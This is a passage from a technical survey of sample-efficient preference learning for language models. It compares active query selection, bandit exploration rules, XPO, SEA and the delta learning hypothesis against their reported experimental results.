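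The threshold depends on $\Delta$, which nobody knows in advance, so Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. Language models can also give many answers of nearly equal quality, which makes $\Delta$ tiny. Even with $\Delta=1$ and an embedding of dimension $d=2{,}000$, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 4 million. The bound describes how the number of labels needed grows, but it is far too loose to set a budget.

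Their practical method, ADPO, instead uses a human label when the reward gap implied by the DPO policy is below 1.5, meaning the policy predicts less than an 82% chance that the higher-reward answer wins. (The paper's formula reverses this inequality, but its explanation and query counts match this description.) This is a form of uncertainty sampling. When the gap is larger, ADPO trains on the policy's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, as if a person had given it.

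Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a model with 7 billion parameters and about 62,000 comparisons. They scored the model by its average result on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning on examples | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO on all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
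| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as full DPO and scored slightly higher. But DPO without any selection had almost reached its final score with 35,700 labels, roughly half the total. When Ji and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, ADPO did worse than DPO stopped early, despite using more labels. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels, and there is no sign in these results that choosing the queries helped by itself.

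ADPO's gain was also uneven. It raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 41.9 to 45.5, but lowered the school mathematics and general knowledge scores by more than a point each. The paper gives one score per setting with no margin of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

### A bound that depends on the difficulty of the pool

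D-optimal and G-optimal design reduce uncertainty about reward gaps even when the preferred answer is already clear. Suppose the estimated gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair of answers and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. We can be almost certain which answer is better in the first pair, but not in the second. G-optimal design would still label the first pair because its interval is wider.

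Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling the second pair. Their aim is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in a fixed pool, so they divide each pair's uncertainty by its reward gap. If $\lambda$ gives the share of labels for each pair, the difficulty of the pool is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta^\top z)^2}$$

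where $H(\lambda)$ is the average information per label. A pool with wide gaps has a small $\rho^*$ and needs few labels. The guarantees of Das and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues don't take this into account and give the same bound for easy and hard pools of the same general kind.

The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun estimate them in rounds. After a first set of labels from a G-optimal design, each round concentrates on pairs whose winner is still unclear and drops those already settled. At the end, the algorithm requests a new label for every query it has made. This doubles the number of labels used in the rounds, but the proof depends on it because the error formula is valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of queries.

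The main term in the resulting bound is $\rho^*$ times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any reliable method needs. Logarithmic factors aside, $\rho^*$ is at most 1.2 times this limit if no reward gap is larger than 2, and at most 7 times if none is larger than 4. The other terms can be much larger in practice. For a test problem with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the first set of labels gives roughly six million at 95% confidence, while Zhao and Jun used 75 in their experiment.

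They also propose a greedy rule that is much simpler to run. It labels the pair with the highest value of

$$\text{width of the uncertainty} - |\text{estimated reward gap}|$$

The two pairs above would score $2-3=-1$ and $0.5-0.2=0.3$, so the second goes to the labeller. In an idealized case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one gap is $\epsilon$ and all the others are 1, the greedy rule needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$ labels and a G-optimal rule needs about $d/\epsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about 200 labels for the greedy rule and 10,000 for the G-optimal rule.

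Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's comparisons, using a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model. They labelled 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared the rule with random selection, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling (which takes the first pair it meets that is not yet clearly settled), APO and D-optimal design. The greedy rule predicted preferences most accurately. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

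They then used each reward model to choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models evaluated the chosen answers, and the greedy rule did better than all five baselines under both. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the margins of error included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy and leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

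In the 100-pair test, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method because it used most of its labels on 40 pairs that had small gaps and nearly the same difference between their two items. Those labels gave little information about the other features. The multi-round algorithm did best, but the test allowed up to 20,000 labels, an average of 200 per pair. Real projects rarely collect more than a few judgements on the same pair.

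Ranking every pair correctly may also be the wrong aim. If 51% of people prefer one answer, choosing the other does almost no harm, yet this method would use most of its labels on such pairs. There is also evidence that near-ties can make poor training data for the policy.

### When the assumptions fail

The main proofs for APO, APPO and Zhao and Jun's algorithm assume a linear reward, fixed features and choices that follow a known formula, usually the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is not linear in the features, more labels make the estimate of $\theta$ more precise, but the intervals shrink around incorrect predictions. Das and colleagues extend APO to more general preference functions. This version keeps every function that fits the labels reasonably well and selects for labeling the pair on which two of them differ most. Searching through all such functions is impractical for a language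 model.

The value of a comparison also depends on how people make mistakes. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information in a comparison with a reward gap of 4 falls from 0.018 to 0.004, because a surprising label is more likely to be an accident. If labellers belong to groups with opposite tastes, no single $\theta$ describes them, and when the groups split evenly over two answers, the model rates the answers as equally good.

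The hardest assumption to keep is that the features are fixed. When a team fine-tunes the whole reward model, the embeddings of all outputs change, including those already labelled. Uncertainty calculated with a matrix $H$ from the old embeddings can then be low for a distinction that the labelled pairs never tested. The team can recompute $H$ by passing every labelled pair through the new model, but the proofs still don't apply, because the features depend on the labels. Zhao and Jun avoided this problem by freezing the language model, but the head can then learn only distinctions already in the embeddings.

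The other language model experiments departed further from the theory.

| Method | What the proof covers | What the language model experiments used |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Loss on the worst prompt, with weighted information | Unweighted scores, large batches and reinforcement learning |
| Mehta and colleagues | Loss on the worst prompt, with a random opponent | Dropout and DPO |
| Ji and colleagues | Total reward lost and labels used | The policy's predicted reward gap, pseudo-labels and DPO |
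| Zhao and Jun | Labels needed to predict every pair correctly | The greedy rule, on frozen features |

Ji and colleagues say their analysis doesn't apply to ADPO, so the gains in these experiments are evidence for the practical methods but don't test the theorems.

The guarantees also apply only to a fixed set of possible answers. Zhao and Jun's guarantee covers only the pairs in the pool, and APO's search compares every possible pair of answers to every prompt, which is impossible for free text, so in practice a team scores a few samples per prompt. As the policy trains, it begins to write answers unlike those samples, and the feature differences between the new answers may point in directions that no labelled pair has covered.

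## Directed exploration while the policy is being trained

Optimal design aims to estimate every reward gap in a pool precisely, including gaps between answers that nobody would want to use. A team training a policy only needs to find better answers than the policy gives now, so its estimates for poor answers can stay rough. The methods for doing this come mostly from bandit theory, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In the standard problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and can learn about each one only by playing it, which may mean spending coins on poor machines that could have gone to the best one.

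### The contextual dueling bandit

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. The context is the prompt, which changes every round. The bandit is "dueling" because the system tries two answers at once and learns only which one a person prefers.

Regret measures what a round of testing costs. Under the Bradley-Terry model it is

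$$R_t = r(x_t,y_t^*) - \tfrac12\big[r(x_t,y_t)+r(x_t,y_t')\big]$$

where $y_t^*$ is the best possible answer to the prompt, and $y_t$ and $y_t'$ are the two that the person sees. If the best answer has a reward of 1.4 and the person sees it beside an answer worth 1.0, the regret is 0.2. Showing the best answer twice would bring the regret to zero, but the label would teach the system nothing. A good algorithm's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round falls towards zero.

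Whether regret matters depends on who is labelling. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and a bad answer makes the service worse for that user. A paid annotator loses nothing by reading a bad answer, so only the quality of the final policy matters. Liu and colleagues call the first problem "explore and exploit" and the second "best arm identification", and they find that different selection rules suit them.

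### Greedy choice, Thompson sampling and optimism

Suppose a reward model has scored three answers to a prompt, and its uncertainty about each follows an independent normal distribution:

| Answer | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z | -0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose also that the system picks one answer to compare with a standard reply. A greedy rule picks X every time. It never tests Y, so the estimate for Y never improves, even though there is a 37% chance that Y is really the better answer. (A greedy rule that picked the top two would compare X with Y here, but a fourth answer with an estimate of 0.9 would shut Y out again.)

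Thompson sampling draws one reward for each answer from that answer's distribution and picks the answer with the highest draw. Y's draw minus X's draw has a mean of -0.2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.61$, so Y beats X in about 37% of draws. Z almost never beats X. The rule therefore tests each answer with about the same probability that the answer is the best. As labels on Y accumulate, its distribution narrows, and the system either adopts Y or stops trying it.

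Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu proposed in 2016, extends this to pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues run it with an epistemic neural network, where picking a head at random takes the place of drawing from a distribution:

1. The language model generates a pool of answers to the prompt.
2. A program picks one head at random and takes the answer which that head scores highest.
3. It picks another head at random and takes that head's favourite, repeating the step until the two answers differ.
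4. If 30 attempts all produce the same answer, it takes the second answer at random from the pool.

In the example, this rule would nearly always send X and Y to the labeller.

Optimism scores each answer by its estimate plus a multiple of its uncertainty, then picks the highest score without any random draws. With a multiple of one standard deviation, X scores 1.1, Y scores 1.4 and Z scores -0.3, so the system tests Y. If Y's true reward is as high as its score, the system has found a better answer. If Y's true reward is 0.8, the system returns to X once the labels have reduced Y's standard deviation below 0.3.

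### Putting a value on information

Suppose we add an answer W with an estimate of -1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A rule based only on uncertainty, measured by the variance of the predicted choice, would pair W with Z, because that variance is about 0.035, compared with 0.019 for X and Y. The label would help rank two bad answers. A Thompson draw ranks W first less than 1% of the time.

Information-directed sampling, from work by Russo and Van Roy in 2014, weighs what a query teaches against what it costs. Their original rule minimizes the squared expected regret divided by the expected information. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) adds the two quantities instead. Applied to a pair of answers, with the value taken as their average reward, its principle is to maximize

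$$\text{expected reward} + \lambda \times \text{mutual information}$$

The pair X and Y has an average reward of 0.9, and labeling it would give about 0.06 bits of information about the rewards. The pair Z and W has an average reward of -1.0, and labeling it would give 0.12 bits. The rule chooses X and Y unless a bit of information is worth more than about 30 points of reward.

The 2025 paper is theoretical. It proves a bound on total regret over $T$ rounds that grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the bound on average regret per round falls as $1/\sqrt T$. The bound also grows with the length of an episode to the power 1.5. If each word-piece counts as a step, an answer of 1,000 word-pieces contributes a factor of about 32,000, so this bound is also too loose to set a budget.

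Valuing information explicitly matters most when asking a question lowers the agent's reward. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a toy problem in which an agent can either act, for a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees, or lose 1 point to ask a human what they prefer. Thompson sampling fails on this problem because it never asks. It chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, and asking, which loses a point, is never best.

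Fixed schedules for asking questions also fail. An agent that asks at least once every 1,000 steps keeps losing at least a point per 1,000 steps, even after it has little left to learn. An agent that asks many questions at the start and then stops may have missed the best action, in which case its loss is also permanent. Jeon and Van Roy see the second pattern in current post-training, where developers collect feedback and then deploy the model without exploring further. They prove that information-directed sampling avoids both kinds of permanent loss in this problem. In the experiments on language models, however, the system makes one query for each prompt and every query counts equally, so the only choice is which answers to compare.

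### Exploring with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules for choosing which answers to label. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and a rule picked two of them. The labels trained only the reward model, not Gemini Nano. To test the reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 new answers and measured how often a simulated rater preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

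| Rule | How it picks two of the 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | At random, with odds that rise with the predicted reward |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted choice varies most between heads |
| Double Thompson sampling | The favourites of two randomly chosen heads |

Double Thompson sampling did best over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Boltzmann sampling was the best rule that used a single reward estimate, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. It worked best at temperatures so low that it nearly always took the top-scoring answers.

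Infomax did very well at first and later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it keeps collecting information whether or not it helps identify good answers, as with W and Z above.

All the methods eventually stopped improving. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of the reward models, which were small heads on a frozen network. The training buffer may have contributed, since it kept only the latest 3,200 comparisons. A fixed language model sets another limit, because the reward model can only choose among the 100 answers it samples.

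A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels and was also used to evaluate the results. Its choices were noisy, matching only about 62% of the time on average when the same question was repeated. But they followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and part of any measured gain may come from learning preferences peculiar to that model.

### Updating the policy as well

SEA (sample-efficient alignment), a method from Liu and colleagues, trains the policy and the reward model together. For each prompt, the current policy writes 20 answers. The first answer of the pair is the one scored highest by a head chosen at random from 20 on a small frozen network. If product users are labelling, the second is the one scored highest by another random head, as in double Thompson sampling. If paid annotators are labelling, SEA picks the answer whose comparison with the first has the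 most uncertain outcome. In the example with W, if X is the first answer, this rule adds Y. It doesn't pair W with Z, because the first answer has to be one that some head scores highest.

After each batch of 128 prompts, the heads train on the labels collected so far and the policy trains on the new pairs. Randomly chosen heads, instead of the labeller, label about 30% of the policy's training pairs. This encourages the policy to write answers that at least one head rates highly, so the next pool contains more answers worth testing.

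Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and up to 50,000 labels from a strong reward model. With DPO as the training method, SEA matched the win rates of passive online training using between a fifth and a half of the labels. It also beat passive training when each of two other methods replaced DPO. They ran each experiment three times.

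Ji and colleagues' results suggested that pseudo-labels, rather than the choice of queries, might produce such savings. Liu and colleagues tested the two effects separately on the smallest model. Active selection beat passive sampling even without pseudo-labels, and adding pseudo-labels improved the policy further. A version that kept the policy fixed and trained only the reward model, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done, stopped improving once the reward model converged.

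They also compared three selection rules on the smallest model:

| Rule | Quality of answers shown during training | Quality of the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| One Thompson choice and one uncertain opponent | Middle | Best |
| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Middle |

Double Thompson sampling protects users, but it tends to compare two answers of similar quality. Liu and colleagues think this slows learning, partly because such pairs give the policy a weaker training signal. That would explain why double Thompson sampling came first in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, where the pairs never trained the policy directly, and last in this one. There is also other evidence that bandit rules can produce poor datasets.

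### Optimism inside the training loss

A team can also direct exploration without measuring uncertainty at all. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add one term to the DPO loss. In each round of their method, XPO, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y$. With the DPO loss summed over all comparisons so far, the new loss is

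$$L_{\mathrm{XPO}}(\pi) = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

Because training reduces the loss, the extra term shifts probability from the reference policy's answers to answers that policy rarely gives. The DPO part of the loss counteracts this shift where the labels show that a familiar answer is good. In DPO, a policy's probabilities also represent rewards, so giving more probability to an untried answer amounts to assuming that it is good until a label shows otherwise. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of this optimism, and the method does not need a committee.

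Xie and colleagues justify the change with a proof that ordinary online DPO can get stuck. In their example, a prompt has two answers and the reference policy hardly ever gives the better one. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays well short of the best for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.01, but only 6 when it is 0.05. The proof therefore shows a serious problem only when the penalty is very weak, and it doesn't cover settings such as the $\beta = 0.1$ that Liu and colleagues used for DPO.

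They also prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on a quantity called coverability, $C$, rather than on how well the reference policy covers good answers. Coverability is the smallest factor for which one fixed distribution gives every output at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy under consideration gives it. With only two answers, $C$ is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one. But the bound on the remaining gap in reward also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 3,000 when $R$ is 4. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, which the extra term makes harder.

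In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for three rounds on labels from a preference model:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the best and worst of eight answers | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

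XPO beat DPO by about two points on each chat test, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these win rates by 3 or 4 points. The model in the last row, from earlier work, used the best and worst of eight generated answers per prompt. It did better than XPO on two of the three tests, but human labellers would have to judge eight answers per prompt instead of two.

Liu and colleagues reran XPO in their own system, updating the policy after every batch. It did slightly better than passive sampling with the 1-billion-parameter model and worse with the two larger ones. They also reran active preference learning (APL), which selects pairs using the rewards implied by a DPO policy. APL learned much faster than passive sampling on the smallest model and about equally fast on the largest. When GPT-4o mini supplied the labels, XPO ended ahead of passive sampling and APL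 ended behind it. SEA stayed ahead of the other methods in both tests, but its developers ran these comparisons.

### Online exploration with 200,000 prompts

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari and colleagues. The policy, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, trained on up to 200,000 different prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices. The same model then estimated how often people would prefer the trained policy to the starting one on 1,000 new prompts.

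| Method | Who writes the answers | Which two are compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest round | Two random samples |
| Online | The current policy | A random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | The current policy | The two of sixteen with the most uncertain outcome |

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. The method picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the 100 heads. This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. Despite the method's name, it doesn't weigh reward against information as the formula above does.

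Its success this time may have to do with the pool of candidates. In the earlier experiment, a fixed model wrote the 100 candidates, so uncertain pairs could include many answers that a good policy would never give. Here the sixteen candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so even the most uncertain pair is relevant to what the policy does now. Hu and colleagues found the same advantage for recent behaviour in simulated control. Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling in the new setting, so this explanation is a guess.

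### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Online updating used to have a serious flaw: after some number of batches, the policy's performance collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with what they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy trains on an answer, the strength and direction of the update depend on

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that the answer beats the other one in the pair, and the nudge $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Suppose the first answer has a 60% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals for the two answers are +0.1 and -0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, a value chosen here for illustration, they become +0.12 and -0.08, so training raises the better answer by more than it lowers the worse one.

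The paper doesn't explain why this works. Perhaps lowering an answer's probability shifts probability to everything else the policy could write, including nonsense, and the nudge offsets that shift. The two older remedies, lowering the learning rate and returning to a policy saved before the collapse, gave worse results.

The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline RLHF, so it combines the effects of online updating, the nudge and the choice of queries. The paper's separate curves for each method show that online RLHF with random pairs does much better than offline RLHF, and that information-directed exploration does better still. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they don't say how many labels either saves alone.

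The gap between the two online curves is the fairest measure of the effect of uncertainty-guided choice, because both methods use the nudge and update after every 64 labels. Their only other difference is that the information-directed version has a more complex main reward head, but the paper reports that this head did not help the other methods.

Several changes contribute to the gap between the offline and online curves. For every 64 labels, the offline method generates 256 answers for labelling and policy training combined, while the online methods generate 2,048. The online methods also train the policy on four times as many ordered pairs, mostly made from the candidates the reward model ranks highest and lowest. Some of the saving in labels therefore comes from extra computing and stronger contrasts in the training pairs, and a team could try both without measuring uncertainty. The reward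 model was also essential. The best version without one improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with the online method.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. They fitted each method's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

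and extended the curves. The training set had 200,000 prompts, so the offline curve runs 5,000 times past the data.

The projection is very sensitive to the slopes. A 10-fold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.7, the saving at a million labels would be about 150-fold. The formula also assumes that every method's win rate keeps rising towards 100%, but every curve levelled off in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments.

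The measured saving is also uncertain because the choices were simulated. Asghari and colleagues argue that their simulator is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are more complex than the trained models can easily represent, as human preferences may be. But the simulator has one set of preferences and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real labellers get tired, miss errors and disagree in ways that don't fit a single reward. A method that searches for uncertain pairs could select a large share of the cases they find hardest to judge.

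The result also seems to rest on one team's experiments so far, and the paper says it doesn't aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce them. SEA is the closest independent comparison, but its two- to fivefold savings came from a single task with smaller models.

Human labelling would also have to become much faster. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 313 rounds, and people have to label each batch before the policy can write the next answers. The six-week contract that Lambert describes, with weekly deliveries, would allow about six rounds. A company could get closer to the online schedule by asking users of its own product to label answers, but then the quality of both answers matters, and the most uncertain pair was the worst choice for users in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

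## Which pairs make good training data for the policy

Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-ties give the most information about rewards, but they may be poor training data for the policy. In several experiments, policies improved more when they trained on pairs in which one answer was much better than the other.

The DPO loss suggests a reason. Take two answers to a prompt. Let $p$ be the first answer's chance of winning according to the policy's implied rewards, and let $p^*$ be the share of people who really prefer it. If a labeller picks the first answer, training moves the policy towards it by an amount proportional to $1-p$. If the labeller picks the second, training moves the policy the other way by an amount proportional to $p$. The average movement is proportional to

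$$p^*(1-p)-(1-p^*)\,p = p^*-p$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so $p$ is 0.5 for every pair. If 95% of people prefer the first answer, the average movement is 0.45. If only 55% do, the average is 0.05, although each label still moves the policy by 0.5 one way or the other. Most projects collect one label per pair, so 45% of the labels on pairs this close would push the policy the wrong way.

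A reward model trains on a loss of the same form, so noisy labels affect it too. But it later has to rank similar answers from the policy, and easy pairs alone may not train it to do that.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can matter more than how good either answer is. According to their hypothesis, there are pairs with both of these properties:

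1. The preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, so fine-tuning on it does harm or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair makes the model better than the preferred answer.

They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers with two or three headings, fewer than it normally wrote.

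| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it kept adding them until almost every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a danger of training on contrasts, which is that the model learns from the pairs which way to change but not when to stop.

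The effect on general quality was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 62.7 when they instead fine-tuned the model on its own answers, and to 63.2 when they reversed the preferences.

Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had collected answers from strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The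 same method also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model.

Labelling pairs by model size was a noisy substitute for judging them. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the same pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, so paying for them brought no overall benefit.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured each gap on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The policy's gain grew with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were as good as the policy's own, improving them further also did little.

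Two pairings made the policy worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's answers as the preferred ones, with rejected answers from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion-parameter model. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair as long as it lowers the rejected one more, and it did so here. Geng and colleagues suggest this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than anything the policy writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

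They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A student classifier trains to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. If $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the two teachers' weights, scaled to length 1, the average update points along

$$\theta_c-\theta_r$$

The better teacher's weights are closer to the true weights, so the difference between the two teachers' weights points partly towards the true weights, even if the student is already more accurate than both teachers. Training can still fail if this difference also points towards the student's existing errors, but that rarely happens when there are many features and the errors are random. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student with 80% accuracy.

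Language models' errors are not random in this sense. If a larger model's answers are both more accurate and longer, training on the difference could make a policy that is already too wordy even wordier.

### Labelling pairs the policy is sure about

A team can look for wide gaps without comparing models of different sizes. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced APL, the method that Liu and colleagues reran. It scores a pair by the difference between the policy's implied rewards $\hat r$ for the two answers, a measure they call certainty:

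$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big| $$

Muldrew and colleagues send the pairs with the largest implied difference in reward for labelling, whereas Ji and colleagues save human labels for pairs with a small one. Muldrew and colleagues also tried predictive entropy, which they computed as the average of $-\log\pi(y \mid x)$ over eight sampled answers, to find prompts on which the policy is unsure what to write. A combined version filters prompts by entropy and then picks the pairs with the largest difference.

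In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 4,000 film-review prompts or 2,048 Reddit posts, and GPT-4 labelled the 128 highest-scoring pairs. DPO then trained the original model afresh on all the labels collected so far. The models had about 800 million parameters. The figures below are win rates, averaged over nine runs, against the original model for film reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

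| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting pairs by certainty could not make a difference in the first round, because the policy and the reference model were still identical and every implied reward was zero. In later rounds, it usually beat random selection by 1 to 6 points. Selecting by entropy alone gave no consistent gain.

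Muldrew and colleagues explain the gain by the size of DPO's updates, which are large when the policy is confidently wrong. This explanation is incomplete, because confident pairs have larger weights on average only if the policy is wrong about them more than half the time. If the policy gives one answer a 90% chance of winning, the update has a weight of 0.1 when the label agrees and 0.9 when it doesn't, while a pair with a 50% prediction always has a weight of 0.5. Another possible explanation is that answers with very different implied rewards also differ more in real quality, so GPT-4 labels them more reliably.

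### A negative result with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined version of APL on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The current policy generated several answers to each prompt, and either APL or random selection chose which pairs to label. The prompts concerned harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The experiments used several reward models and three versions of GPT-5 as judges, one at a time.

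APL had no consistent advantage over random selection in win rate. With a strong reward model as judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with either method won 50 to 60% of comparisons against its starting version. Each round of querying and updating also took about 20 times as long with APL as with random selection.

Win rates could be misleading. With a weak judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. APL's one clear benefit was preventing such collapses in Gemma-2B, an older and more fragile model. With a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered Gemma's benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because a few runs failed badly. Average accuracy barely changed under APL.

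Oh and colleagues suggest that modern pretrained models need little steering, and that any pair of the current policy's answers is useful enough. Other teams' results roughly fit this. APL helped models with about 800 million parameters in its developers' tests. In Liu and colleagues' rerun, it helped the smallest model but not the largest. These experiments also differed in tasks and training methods, so model strength may not explain the different results. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and their result doesn't rule out gains from other rules. Asghari and colleagues' rule, for example, clearly beat random pairs.

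### Nine rules on the same prompts

The ActiveUltraFeedback experiments make the broadest comparison. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write one answer to every prompt in a set of about 60,000. A rule selected one pair of answers per prompt. A language model, Qwen 3 235B, then scored both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average became the preferred answer. The researchers trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting dataset, one as a policy with DPO and one as a reward model.

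Five of the rules use an epistemic neural network, which is retrained after every 64 prompts and gives each answer a range of plausible rewards. The four answers from the bandit example show how the rules differ. Their ranges, taken as one standard deviation either side of the estimate, are 0.9 to 1.1 for X, 0.2 to 1.4 for Y, -0.7 to -0.3 for Z and -2.5 to -0.5 for W.

| Rule | Pair it selects | Choice in the example |
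|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The pair whose chance of a win has the widest plausible range | Z and W |
| Double Thompson sampling | The highest answers in two random draws from the ranges | X and Y |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, and its most dangerous rival | X and Y |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | The highest answer in one random draw and the lowest in another | X or Y, nearly always with W |
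| DeltaUCB | The pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other | Y and W |

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs of answers with a wide gap in quality. Both methods still explore, because an answer with a wide range of plausible scores can look like the best or the worst.

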